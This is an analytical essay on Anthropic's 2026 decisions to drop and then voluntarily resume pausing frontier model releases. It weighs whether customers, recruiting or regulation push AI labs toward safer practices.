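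Anthropic made a larger change on November 30, when Amodei announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). He also disclosed a delay in training (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help improve future ones, and that period could grow (The Straits Times, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*).

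In February, Anthropic dropped its duty to pause. Nine months later it paused voluntarily, apparently without meeting either condition in Appendix A. The pause weakens the claim that no lab can slow down alone. But Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 only weeks earlier, so customers still had a very recent model, and the pause will do the company little harm at first. The harm will grow if competitors release better models while Anthropic waits.

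Customers don't appear to have prompted the pause. Amodei presented Anthropic's voluntary steps as demonstrating the principles he wants in legislation. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, notes that the AI safety community was increasingly criticizing the company. Anthropic's shares jumped on the news, so investors didn't seem to expect a ruinous loss of business. They may also have taken the pause as a sign that the next model was unusually powerful.

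### Does joint pacing concede that customers are not enough?

Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown in AI development would give labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which implies that a lab slowing down alone would sacrifice some. If customers reliably preferred the slower, safer lab, it would gain an advantage instead, and rivals would have to slow down too to compete for those customers.

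*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes the race to the top mainly through hiring rather than customers. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. He says those companies then almost always become much more interested in the practice. He adds that customers or the media "sometimes" have a similar effect. Mowshowitz likes this approach but worries that candidates may name a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would mislead other companies about what recruits care about.

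Amodei still thinks the race to the top is a powerful counterweight to commercial pressure, and the use of embedded evaluators is some evidence for his view. His position is consistent if example and competition can spread practices such as outside evaluation but only an agreement or a law can make everyone slow down.

### What the February decision says about customers

Anthropic loosened its pledge while its share of business customers was rising quickly, so winning customers was not enough to keep the pledge in place. Customers may still have had an effect, but we can't observe what Anthropic would have done with fewer of them. If it had been struggling to win customers, it might have dropped the pledge a year earlier, or dropped its existing biological safeguards as well.

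Success could also have made the pledge harder to keep. If a pause cuts sales by a tenth, a lab with $1 billion in revenue loses $100 million, while one with $50 billion loses $5 billion and may have more investors to answer to. But the larger lab can better afford the loss. Anthropic paused in November, when it was much bigger than it had been in February.

Anthropic said it made the February change because it feared falling behind other developers, and it did not cite customer complaints. But businesses chose Claude largely for its capability and would probably move some of their work elsewhere if it fell behind. Customers can therefore add to the pressure not to pause even if none of them asks for a less safe product.

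The November pause could provide better evidence than the February decision. If competitors release stronger models and Anthropic's customers mostly stay, other labs will think they can pause on their own and keep most of their customers. If many leave, rivals will learn that they can win business by refusing to pause.
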